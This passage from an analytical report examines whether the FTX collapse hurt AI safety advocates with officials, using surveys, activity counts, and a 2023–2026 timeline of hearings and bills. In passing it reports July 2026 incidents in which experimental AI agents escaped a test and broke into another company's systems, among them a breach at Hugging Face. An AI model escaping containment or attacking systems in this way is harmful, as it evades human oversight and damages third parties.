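### Old grants on a new map

In 2026, the Stanford Review, a student publication at Stanford University, used the defunct Future Fund's grant list in an investigation of the campaign for an AI slowdown. The Review claims to have found evidence that effective altruists planned to turn public opinion in favour of a slowdown. It says they exploited an incident in July in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

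They take each person or group behind a call for caution and look for a link to the movement, such as grants, past jobs, political donations, marriages, old flatmates or accounts on the effective altruism forum. A few of these links involve FTX. The review notes that the Future Fund was among the largest donors to Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the July incident. That tie is direct, though old. In another case, the connection is that someone used to date Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda.

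The treatment of Page Hedley shows how a grant list can mislead. Hedley helps lead Guidelight, one of two nonprofits that supported an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for a slowdown. The writers point out that he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. (The fund had listed $15 million by June 2022, so a later grant may explain the difference.) But Hedley worked there from 2024 to 2025, and the Future Fund had stopped paying grants in 2022. Longview was also meant to pass the $15 million on to others.

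If each person has ties this loose to 20 others, two steps reach as many as 400 people and three steps as many as 8,000. Many of those ties will overlap, so the real numbers would be lower. But AI safety is a small field, and a map drawn this way will connect most people who work in it to Bankman-Fried, whether or not he influenced them.

The label "effective altruist" needs the same care. The evidence is good for some people. Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, founded an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015, according to the review. Hedley spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. A forum account is much weaker evidence, since critics and curious outsiders can open one too. The writers call Jason Crawford, the founder of an institute where another Guidelight leader had worked, a "fellow effective altruist" without giving evidence, then use his supposed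 membership to tie his former employee to the movement. They never distinguish people who belong to effective altruism from people who have only taken its money or worked with its members, so readers can't tell how many belong.

Parts of the investigation are still useful. It is fair to want to know that a few donors fund many of the groups asking for the same policy. The writers also found signs that somebody prepared the Anthropic researcher's resignation carefully. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he announced it, and a lawyer at Encode, the other nonprofit behind the open letter, was among the first to share the announcement. That looks like an organised press launch, which is common among advocates of all kinds. It doesn't show that the warning was insincere or that anyone planned the July incident.

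The review itself contains evidence that officials were not keeping their distance. By its count, 27 members of Congress reposted the researcher's announcement. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who in 2024 had wanted to know what the threat was, introduced a bill two days after the July incident was disclosed and said that the danger was "no longer theoretical". The writers suspect that donations from Anthropic explain his change of position, but Lieu had said in advance what would change his mind, and it had since happened.

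Critics who question how AI safety advocates are funded no longer need to cite FTX. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules, has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors other than Anthropic and won't name those donors. The donors who did come forward include researchers with links to effective altruism. An official who dislikes hidden money has more reason to be suspicious of this funding than of a 2022 grant, because it is recent and meant to win elections.

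### Commentators, and critics on the left

Writers outside government invoked Bankman-Fried much more often than officials did. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), published on the conservative site HotAir on 18 September, made him central to the charge. The crypto news site Protos brought him into *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a story about Irreplaceable, a group that was recruiting students for walkouts over AI. Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 and does not disclose its donors. Protos showed that one of the group's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, but it did not show that any FTX money had reached the group.

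Other conservatives stayed closer to the memo's themes. Carroll's *Effective altruism* (2026) called the movement the "atheist religion" of the global tech elite. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* criticized Peter Singer's views on infanticide, an old article about killing predators to spare their prey, and the movement's concern for shrimp. Its paragraph explaining "earning to give" did not mention Bankman-Fried, the obvious example.

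Left-wing critics had the least sympathy for Trump's campaign and made the most serious use of FTX. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) wrote in The Nation that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump had complained about. In October The New Republic ran an essay on the movement that opened with the collapse. The writer argues that effective altruism, and longtermism above all, gives rich people permission to pursue wealth and power, because they can always say that the money will do good one day. The main example is Bankman-Fried, who the writer recalls admitted to a journalist after the crash that his talk of altruism had been a cover for that pursuit. The writer adds that Bankman-Fried had apparently thought of buying the island nation of Nauru as a refuge from the apocalypse.

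This is the view that the movement's ideas encouraged the fraud, though the writer says the criticism doesn't apply to everyone in the movement. It is an awkward argument to use against AI safety advocates. If the danger is that tech billionaires use stories about the future to excuse themselves, a law that makes their companies report accidents, such as the RAISE Act, seems like a reasonable response. A progressive official could agree with all of the criticism of Bankman-Fried and still vote for that law.

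There is little evidence about Democrats in politics. Curi and Caputo quote an anonymous Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, as saying of effective altruists, "What they believe is crazy. And it's dangerous." The donor complained about the movement's beliefs and its claims on AI safety. The clearest case of FTX coming up in the party's politics in this period was the Manhattan primary, where the people using Bankman-Fried's name were trying to sway Democratic voters and included major donors to Trump.

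### The replies

Peter Singer answered the administration in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He writes that he first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire, and asks how a government that created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He says donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which expects the money to save over 340,000 lives. Singer also says the memo's author exaggerates his importance by calling him the movement's philosophical point of reference, and brings up his most controversial opinions on other subjects without showing that they ever influenced the movement.

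Singer does not mention Bankman-Fried in the column. He was going through the administration's charges, and fraud wasn't among them. Embarrassment could also explain the omission, since no defender of effective altruism gains by reminding people of Bankman-Fried. Jamil's *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), a post in Singer's voice on his newsletter, again discusses the shrimp. It claims that most people who are familiar with the movement's principles support it, though people who have learned them are not typical.

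Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism saw the attention as a chance to explain effective altruism better. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at a conference in New York, said that without the movement's pioneers, nobody would take AI safety very seriously even now.

Singer's defence does more for effective altruism than for the people who lobby on AI. He cites a 2024 survey in which 61% of about 1,850 members would have spent the movement's resources on present suffering and only 35% on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised some members for focusing too much on extinction risk. A White House aide could conclude from this that the movement is fine and its AI wing is the problem. Singer seems to recognise that risk, because he goes on to argue that controlling AI is no longer a long-term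 question, and that Trump is turning it into a partisan weapon as he did with climate change.

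## What surveys and activity counts show

Many people who saw the Defense Department's September 2026 post "Americanism, not effective altruism" had probably never heard of the movement. In early 2025, at most one American adult in fifty could explain effective altruism. At least ten times as many had heard of Bankman-Fried, but most of them didn't know the movement existed, so they could not have held his crimes against it.

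### The American public

These figures come from *Pulse*, Rethink Priorities' repeated survey of American adults about charity and the causes effective altruists favour. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that also surveys the movement's members. Open Philanthropy paid for the first wave of Pulse. The researchers questioned 4,890 adults online between July and September 2024, then about 5,600 between February and April 2025.

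In the second wave, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up, so the 12% must include many who hadn't heard of effective altruism. The researchers therefore asked anyone who claimed to understand the term "effective altruism" to explain it. According to Rethink Priorities, between 1% and 2% of adults passed the looser of two tests, which required only an allusion to the movement's ideas, and about 1% passed the stricter one.

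In a later wave of the survey, 16% said they had heard of FTX and 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried, down three and two points respectively from the first wave. Nobody checked these claims, but most are probably genuine, because only about 2% of people in the first wave claimed to know of Jim Spacer, a fictitious person.

The survey's findings about people who know effective altruism come from about 56 to 112 of its 5,600 respondents, or one to two percent. The true count may differ a little because the researchers adjust their results to match the adult population. They did not identify any of these respondents as a policymaker. If Congress employs 20,000 people in a country of 260 million adults, a random sample of 5,600 would include an average of 0.4 congressional employees.

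Officials probably know more about the movement than the public does. Awareness was higher among men, people between 25 and 45, people with high incomes, and graduates, especially those of elite universities. Many congressional staffers fit that description, so the national figure is too low for them, but nobody knows by how much.

In the second wave, 65% to 70% of people who knew of effective altruism felt positive about it and 20% to 28% felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower on average than those who hadn't, at 4.4 against 5.6 among people who passed the stricter test and 4.5 against 5.5 on the looser one. If the two groups felt the same, gaps this large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. The text of the write-up doesn't state the scale, but if it was the common seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral, people who knew of FTX were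 still slightly positive on average.

That gap of about one point is only a correlation and does not show how much damage FTX did, because people who already disliked the movement may have paid more attention to its scandal. In the first wave, nine people alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. All nine viewed effective altruism negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone who did. Rethink Priorities warned that these people may have already disliked the movement and appreciated having a concrete example to point to.

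People who follow technology news closely are more likely to know about FTX and to have read other criticism of effective altruism, which could also explain both the knowledge and the dislike.

The researchers also counted anyone who mentioned Bankman-Fried when explaining effective altruism as passing the stricter test, so the group that knew of FTX could include people who had heard of effective altruism only through the fraud. FTX may well have shaped these people's opinion of the movement, but it can't have lowered it, because they had no earlier opinion.

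Researchers could test this better by comparing the same people's views before and after the collapse, or by telling a random half of a sample about FTX and then asking everyone what they think of the movement.

Attitudes can also become less favorable for reasons unrelated to FTX. At the end of each wave, people who hadn't heard of effective altruism read a short description of it, which mentioned AI as one of its concerns. They had only just learned that the movement existed, so they were unlikely to be thinking of its former donor. Yet between the two waves, the share who responded positively fell from 73% to 67% among Democrats and from 59% to 50% among Republicans.

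### Students and members

In the earliest surveys, few people outside the effective altruism movement mentioned FTX. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West and colleagues, 2023) collected these surveys for the movement's forum in June 2023. Ben West was then interim managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he had an interest in the answer. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities asked university students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Of the 233 who had encountered it, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Among members of the general public who knew of the movement, about 99% didn't mention FTX.

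One reader objected that these questions would miss most of the harm. A student who heard of effective altruism from a friend in 2021, and thought less of it after the fraud, could answer both truthfully without mentioning FTX. The reader suggested asking people what concerns, if any, they had about the movement. That would have been a better question, and it would work for officials too.

Members of the movement reacted much more strongly. When Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022, their satisfaction with the community had fallen to about 7.5 on a ten-point scale, a drop of between half a point and one point. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Among 951 members who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% were less satisfied afterward, 53% had not changed and 4% were more satisfied.

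West and colleagues concluded that the collapse had not affected attitudes "very much" overall. Several readers thought this was too optimistic, and they had a point about the members. One noted that such satisfaction scores usually fall between 7 and 9.5, because people who are deeply unhappy with a movement leave it. A fall of up to a point therefore covers much of that range. Satisfaction had a standard deviation of 1.66 in the *EA Survey 2022*, so the fall was 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. A reader of *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, the original report on the December survey, added that people who had already left over FTX might not have answered.

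Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, a follow-up published in March 2024, reported that members' trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than in December 2022. In response to FTX, 46% of members wanted the community to change more than it already had, while 26% disagreed. FTX was not the only cause of the low trust, since there were other scandals in 2023, including ones over sexual misconduct by one prominent member and an old racist email by another.

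So the people who knew most about the link between FTX and effective altruism reacted most strongly to it. Officials who dealt with AI safety advocates knew more about it than the students but less than the members. They also had less reason than members to feel betrayed, because most had never admired the movement's leaders or planned a career around their advice. The members' loss of trust suggests that informed people could take the scandal badly, but it is weaker evidence of how badly officials took it.

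### Pledges, donors and newsletters

Surveys depend on what people choose to tell a researcher. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2023, instead compares what people did before and after the collapse.

| Activity | Before the collapse | After it |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges to Giving What We Can | Monthly rate in 2022 | About 70% lower in 2023 |
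| Subscribers to the movement's newsletter | Up by 289 a month | Down by 153 a month |
| Donors to EA Funds, December compared with November | 36% more, on average over five years | 6% more in 2022 |
| Logged-in users of the movement's forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Unchanged in the year to August 2023 |

Some of these changes look more dramatic than they were. Giving What We Can gained only 131 pledges between April and September 2023, so a few dozen more or fewer would change the total noticeably. The Centre for Effective Altruism later found an error in its newsletter figures and said that subscriptions had been flat since mid-2023, rather than still falling.

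Even so, FTX very probably caused part of the decline. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, thought the analysis overstated the effect but confirmed that the daily number of new pledgers dropped sharply in mid-November 2022. Bad markets had begun to hurt donations earlier that year, and Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value before FTX failed. Falling crypto prices also would not explain why people spent less time on a forum.

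These numbers could have fallen even if people thought no less of effective altruism. As part of the legal response to the collapse, the board of the charity that housed Giving What We Can told it to pause its giving-season campaigns. The Centre for Effective Altruism and many other organisations also cut their outreach. These decisions came so soon after the bankruptcy that the timing of the declines can't separate their effect from that of a loss of trust. The counts also aren't fully independent, because people sign up for the newsletter on the introductory web page whose traffic had fallen.

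The comparison also starts from an unusual peak, because MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022 with a large publicity campaign. Interest would have fallen afterwards in any case. An outreach worker at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and steers many people towards AI safety, said several of its counts dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered by the third quarter. It had spent very little on marketing at the end of 2022. One reader replied that public interest in AI grew enormously in 2023, so a movement known for worrying about AI should have grown quickly, and a return to normal was a poor result.

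From talking to fundraisers, West and colleagues guessed that the collapse had hardly affected fundraising for particular causes, apart from the loss of FTX's own money, but had done mild to moderate harm to fundraising for effective altruism itself. If officials thought like donors, an advocate who talked about testing AI models would have had less trouble than one who talked about effective altruism. But the guess rests on anecdotes, and donors who already give to a cause know far more about it than a typical official does.

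These counts suggest that advocates could have lost ground without officials turning them away, though none of them measures how officials behaved. In the December 2022 survey, 38% of members said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with effective altruism. Freeman also found that people who would normally have spoken up for his organisation had become less willing to. If advocates in Washington were equally embarrassed, some may have asked for fewer meetings, and anyone counting meetings would have mistaken the advocates' reluctance for distrust among senators.

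### "Unusually spooked"

West and colleagues mention policy in one brief remark. They had heard claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. They found this plausible, but West thought effective altruists overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles, and he guessed that those in policy do too.

The phrase could refer to officials or to effective altruists who work with them, and West's doubt makes more sense if the claims came from the second group. Those effective altruists were well placed to know, since an advocate who visits congressional offices every week might hear a complaint that no national survey would pick up. But in early 2023 that advocate was probably reading about FTX every day on the movement's forum, and could easily have taken it as a snub when a staffer cancelled a meeting because of a vote.

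The remark shows that the worry existed by June 2023, but not how many people shared it or whether any official had caused it. A reader of the same post asked whether anyone had surveyed groups close to the movement, such as AI researchers, who might have a much worse opinion of it than the general public. The reply was that no plans for such a survey were known.

### Whether worry about AI depends on the movement

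Officials who distrust AI safety advocates may still have to deal with voters who are worried about AI. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, a few weeks after the administration's attacks. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that its growth would lead to human extinction. Two-thirds of respondents, and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

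The published results don't include a question about effective altruism, and no known poll since September 2026 has included one. The administration's attacks have probably made the movement better known than it was in early 2025. But if 2% of adults still know what it is, and all of them see a high risk of extinction, the other 31 of the 33 percentage points would come from people who don't know the movement. Its reputation can't directly affect their views.

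Public concern about AI also grew over time. Between April 2023 and the summer of 2024, a period that included Bankman-Fried's trial and sentencing, the share of Americans who told Rethink Priorities that they didn't worry about AI at all fell from 27% to 19%. If public concern had depended on effective altruism's reputation, it should have weakened in those months. By March 2026, 55% of adults in a Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*).

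Other polls show a less steady rise in concern about AI. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in a few months, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Neither pattern follows the news about FTX. Much of this worry is about jobs, electricity bills and schools, which matter to many people who have never thought about extinction.

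Trump's hostility may matter more to public opinion than Bankman-Fried's fraud. In the 2024 Pulse survey, Republicans and Democrats rated the importance of AI risk about equally. In the October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The questions differed, so the results don't prove that the parties have moved apart. But the 2026 gap is what you would expect if Republican voters were following Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, and they could do that without having heard of effective altruism.

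Even Trump's voters were divided over his position. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just as the attacks began. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted to pause development of the most advanced models and 40% wanted it to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

A senator whose voters want tougher rules therefore has a reason to support a bill, whatever she thinks of the people who drafted it.

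### A survey that would answer the question

A survey of legislative staff could test most of this directly. Researchers should question the people who handle technology policy in congressional offices and committees, then their counterparts in a few state legislatures, which also pass laws on AI. They would need to promise anonymity and should take no money from effective altruists or AI companies, since staffers might doubt the motives of either.

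Researchers should start with open questions that don't mention FTX, such as which organisations have contacted staffers about AI, whether they know who funds them, and whether there are any they would rather not deal with, and why. Staffers who then bring up Bankman-Fried have made the connection themselves. Direct questions about him should come last, because asking them earlier would tell other staffers about a link they had never heard of. Researchers could also borrow the made-up terms and written explanations from Pulse to identify staffers who only think they know what effective altruism is.

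An experiment should follow. Each staffer reads about an invented group that wants a meeting about testing AI models, and the researchers choose at random what she learns about its money:

1. nothing;
2. a grant from a foundation with no tie to effective altruism;
3. a grant from a foundation that belongs to the movement;
4. a grant from the FTX Future Fund in 2022.

The staffer then says how much she trusts the group and whether she would meet with it. The difference between answers to the second and third versions shows the effect of the movement's money in general, and the difference between the third and fourth shows what FTX adds. Because each staffer sees only one version, nobody has to admit to holding a grudge over FTX.

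The main difficulty is finding enough staffers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ in the share who would agree to a meeting, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each version needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

staffers. If half of them would normally agree and FTX reduced that to 30%, about 90 per version would be enough. But if FTX did only as much harm as one blacklisted co-worker did in Hollywood, a 13% reduction, the share would fall from 50% to 43.5%, and the survey would need about 920 per version. Congress has 535 voting members. With one or two technology staffers in each office, there aren't enough people for even two versions at the top of that range, let alone four.

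The researchers could address this by asking each staffer to rate ten invented groups that differ in funding, expertise and policy. Two hundred staffers would then give 2,000 ratings. These would provide less information than ratings from 2,000 different people, because someone who is suspicious of one group tends to be suspicious of the others, but the researchers could compare how each staffer rated the different groups.

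The researchers could check whether staffers act on what they say by comparing their answers with witness lists and, where offices agree, with meeting calendars. They could also check whether any distrust lasts by repeating the survey every two years and comparing staffers who worked in Congress in November 2022 with those who arrived later. If only the earlier staffers gave a lower rating to the group with the FTX grant, the effect would probably fade as they left. If the newcomers did so too, somebody must have passed the story on to them.

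The groups should stay fictional, even though real names would make the answers more convincing. Telling several hundred staffers about a real group's old FTX grant could create the distrust the researchers are trying to measure.

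## What governments did after the collapse

Without a survey of staffers, the best remaining evidence is whom officials met, whom they appointed and which laws they passed. In 2023, within twelve months of the bankruptcy, a Senate subcommittee, the White House and the British government all took up AI safety. This suggests that FTX had not made AI safety advocates unwelcome.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

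| Date | What officials did | Part that EA-linked people or groups played |
|---|---|---|
| May and July 2023 | A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held hearings on rules for AI | Amodei testified in July, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose research centre Open Philanthropy had funded |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests | RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, reportedly helped to draft the order |
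| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park | Paul Christiano, a researcher whose work EA donors had funded, advised the British taskforce on advanced AI |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models | Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety testing of the largest models | The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill |
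| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | Safety groups belonged to a broad alliance against the ban |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Encode, which has funding from the EA-linked donor Jaan Tallinn, co-sponsored it |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act | Bankman-Fried's super PAC had once supported its author, Bores |
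| July to November 2026 | Members of Congress introduced several bills on advanced AI | Advocates briefed members and testified |

Some of these people had ties to FTX itself. When Amodei testified on 25 July 2023, the bankruptcy estate still owned nearly 8% of his company. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which had accepted a grant from FTX's foundation. The government appointed him to the American institute in April 2024, the month after Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried, although some staff at the institute's parent agency had reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism.

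Christiano's case is about as direct a test as the public record offers, but it is flawed because officials announce the people they appoint and not the candidates they ruled out over an old grant.

The timing doesn't fit contagion well either, because the harm should have returned around the trial. The organisers of the Bletchley summit spent months planning it while Bankman-Fried was awaiting trial and then on trial, and they still put catastrophic risk on the agenda. The verdict can't have influenced the summit, which closed hours before the jury in Manhattan convicted him.

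California Governor Gavin Newsom ruled on two AI bills by state senator Scott Wiener, exactly a year apart. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had taken Bankman-Fried's money, co-sponsored the first bill, yet it passed both houses in 2024. Newsom vetoed it, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models and would miss smaller ones in risky uses. In 2025 he signed a milder bill that relied mainly on disclosure. This sequence is consistent with reputational damage from FTX that faded after three years. It is also consistent with Newsom disliking a strict bill and accepting a mild one, which fits the reasons he gave.

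The Senate voted 99 to 1 on the state-law ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote is weak evidence of the standing of AI safety advocates in particular. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the alliance behind the vote as "almost impossibly broad", and it included child safety groups, labor unions and right-wing populists. A senator could vote with that alliance and still dislike its EA-linked members.

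### Six members in a conference room

By early 2026 many people had lost interest in the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says "we moved on" after more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had not moved on. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI. Soares told Matt Stieb of Intelligencer that he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention, but that when he went to Washington in the autumn of 2026 to meet one representative, others kept stopping in. About six members came through the conference room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the account in his newsletter, thezvi, and adds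 that the book had already persuaded Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, that AI could wipe out humanity.

Soares was describing his own success, and six members are a little over 1% of the House. But his example is hard to reconcile with the view that officials still shun people connected to effective altruism, because he comes from the overlapping rationalist community and his message is extremely alarming.

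His earlier struggle for attention is harder to interpret. The FTX collapse could have contributed to it, but so could his message, since he was telling busy people that a technology they had barely used might kill everyone.

At about the same time, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that attack computer systems without human direction. Three of the five witnesses came from AI safety organisations: METR and Apollo Research, which test models, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. An observer who posts as Tenobrus reported that every senator there seemed to want new laws and stricter liability for developers. The witness list is stronger evidence of the advocates' standing than the enthusiasm of Tenobrus and Mowshowitz, who both worry about AI themselves.

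Members also wrote bills, though none had become law by late November.

- On 23 July Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach that prompted it began inside a test, with an unreleased model.
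- The same day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.
- On 23 September Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until federal oversight exists, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

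Solender (2026) found in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members called for action in September, but Republican leaders showed little urgency. House Democrats then elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post by acclamation, and their party won both chambers in November. In an exit poll reported in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

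Even so, the new majority may not give AI its own committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Advocates could easily mistake this effort to protect jurisdiction for a snub.

### Why success doesn't prove there was no harm

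OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Any comparison of advocates' access before and after the collapse is therefore also a comparison of access before and after millions of people first talked to a capable AI model. Roughly,

change in access = effect of growing interest in AI − harm from FTX + effect of everything else.

Only the left-hand side is observable. Suppose that EA-linked witnesses appeared at 10 hearings in 2022 and 30 in 2023 (again, invented numbers). If the FTX collapse had cut their invitations by 13%, the figure from the Hollywood blacklist, they would otherwise have appeared at 30 / 0.87, or about 34, hearings in 2023. Nobody would notice four or five missing invitations in a year when the total tripled.

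The collapse could also have done harm that counts don't capture. Without it, a sponsor might have introduced a stronger bill, or the same bill a year earlier. Officials who wanted to hear warnings about AI from people with no association with FTX could also have invited witnesses from outside the effective altruism movement. At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei and Russell testified alongside Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who was famous long before effective altruists took an interest in AI. If officials preferred such witnesses because of FTX, AI safety would have gained attention while advocates from the movement lost influence.

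The successes still show that the harm had limits. If officials had generally refused to deal with anyone who had a financial tie to FTX, Amodei would not have testified and Christiano would not have got his job. But everything in the table is compatible with a moderate loss of trust.

### Other reasons officials had to turn away

The same caution applies to advocates' failures, because officials had several new reasons to distrust advocates after 2022. The crisis at OpenAI is the hardest of these to separate from FTX.

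On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after Bankman-Fried's conviction, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

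An official could hold the crisis against EA-linked advocates without considering FTX, because people who worried about reckless use of power had used their own power suddenly, failed to explain why, and lost. Another official might conclude instead that a company's board can't restrain it, so the government will have to. The crisis could therefore have hurt the advocates' reputation for judgement while helping their case for regulation.

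A staffer who became less receptive to the advocates in December 2023 might have been reacting to Bankman-Fried's conviction, Altman's dismissal or Politico's report on the fellows. All three came within about five weeks, and no record of her meetings could show which one changed her view. They may also have reinforced each other, since someone who already thought of effective altruists as the people who trusted Bankman-Fried would have been quicker to believe the worst about OpenAI's board.

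The effects of the change of administration in January 2025 are easier to separate from those of FTX, because most of the officials who had dealt with advocates under Biden left, along with any grudge they held over FTX. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. The new officials had their own political reasons to distrust advocates. Curi and Caputo report that the White House and its allies see Anthropic as full of Biden-era liberals, Democrats and "strange Californians".

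Democrats as well as Republicans were suspicious of the movement's background, and would have been even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that Black lawmakers in particular worried that the generally white and privileged people in effective altruism would overlook the harm existing AI systems do to marginalised communities. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said the technology world is not an area that "often selects for diversity of America".

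The AI industry had meanwhile built up its own access. According to Sludge (2026), congressional staff went on an industry-funded trip to Austin in the spring of 2026, including the legislative directors of Lieu and another co-chair of the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after they returned, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have required audits of large developers every six months but barred states from making new AI rules for three years. The trip shows that the industry was also competing for the staff's time, though not that it shaped the draft, which must have taken much longer than four days to write. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups also promoted much of the online criticism of advocates that autumn, though he concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting the warnings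 too.

Advocates also gave some lawmakers new reasons to resent them. Leicht, who liked the June draft, complains that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a prominent safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan over it. He fears that politicians with ideas of their own will now expect "a stern talking to and an ad". But resentment need not stop a lawmaker from moving towards the advocates' position. In November Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, which met one of the main objections to the draft. The group may have influenced her, or she may have been responding to her party's election victory.

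Some distrust came from the warnings themselves. One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". This is one of the few cases in which an official explained why advocates lost standing, and the reason given was their forecasts. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI. When GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users, David Sacks said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Forecasts that seem to have failed can reduce trust in a forecaster, regardless of who paid for the work.

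Other officials suspected that AI companies were issuing apocalyptic warnings for profit. Republicans in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) dismissed the warnings as a money grab. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) lists marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture (companies shaping the rules to suit themselves) as reasonable charges against these companies. This distrust extends to advocates with ties to Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of those ties are older than the Future Fund, since Open Philanthropy reportedly made its grant to OpenAI in 2017.

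In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers". An office that refused to meet an AI safety advocate that month had a more urgent reason than FTX's bankruptcy three years earlier.

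AI incidents had the opposite effect. In August, after the breach at Hugging Face, Casar and other members asked the Speaker to hold hearings with the heads of AI companies, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). In September, a warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, drew in many more members. Even Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who heads the Commerce Committee, said "This is scary stuff", as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. These events made the subject seem more urgent, so the crowd in Soares's conference room doesn't show that officials had forgiven anyone for FTX, and most of them had probably never blamed Soares for it.

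### Groups with FTX money and groups without it

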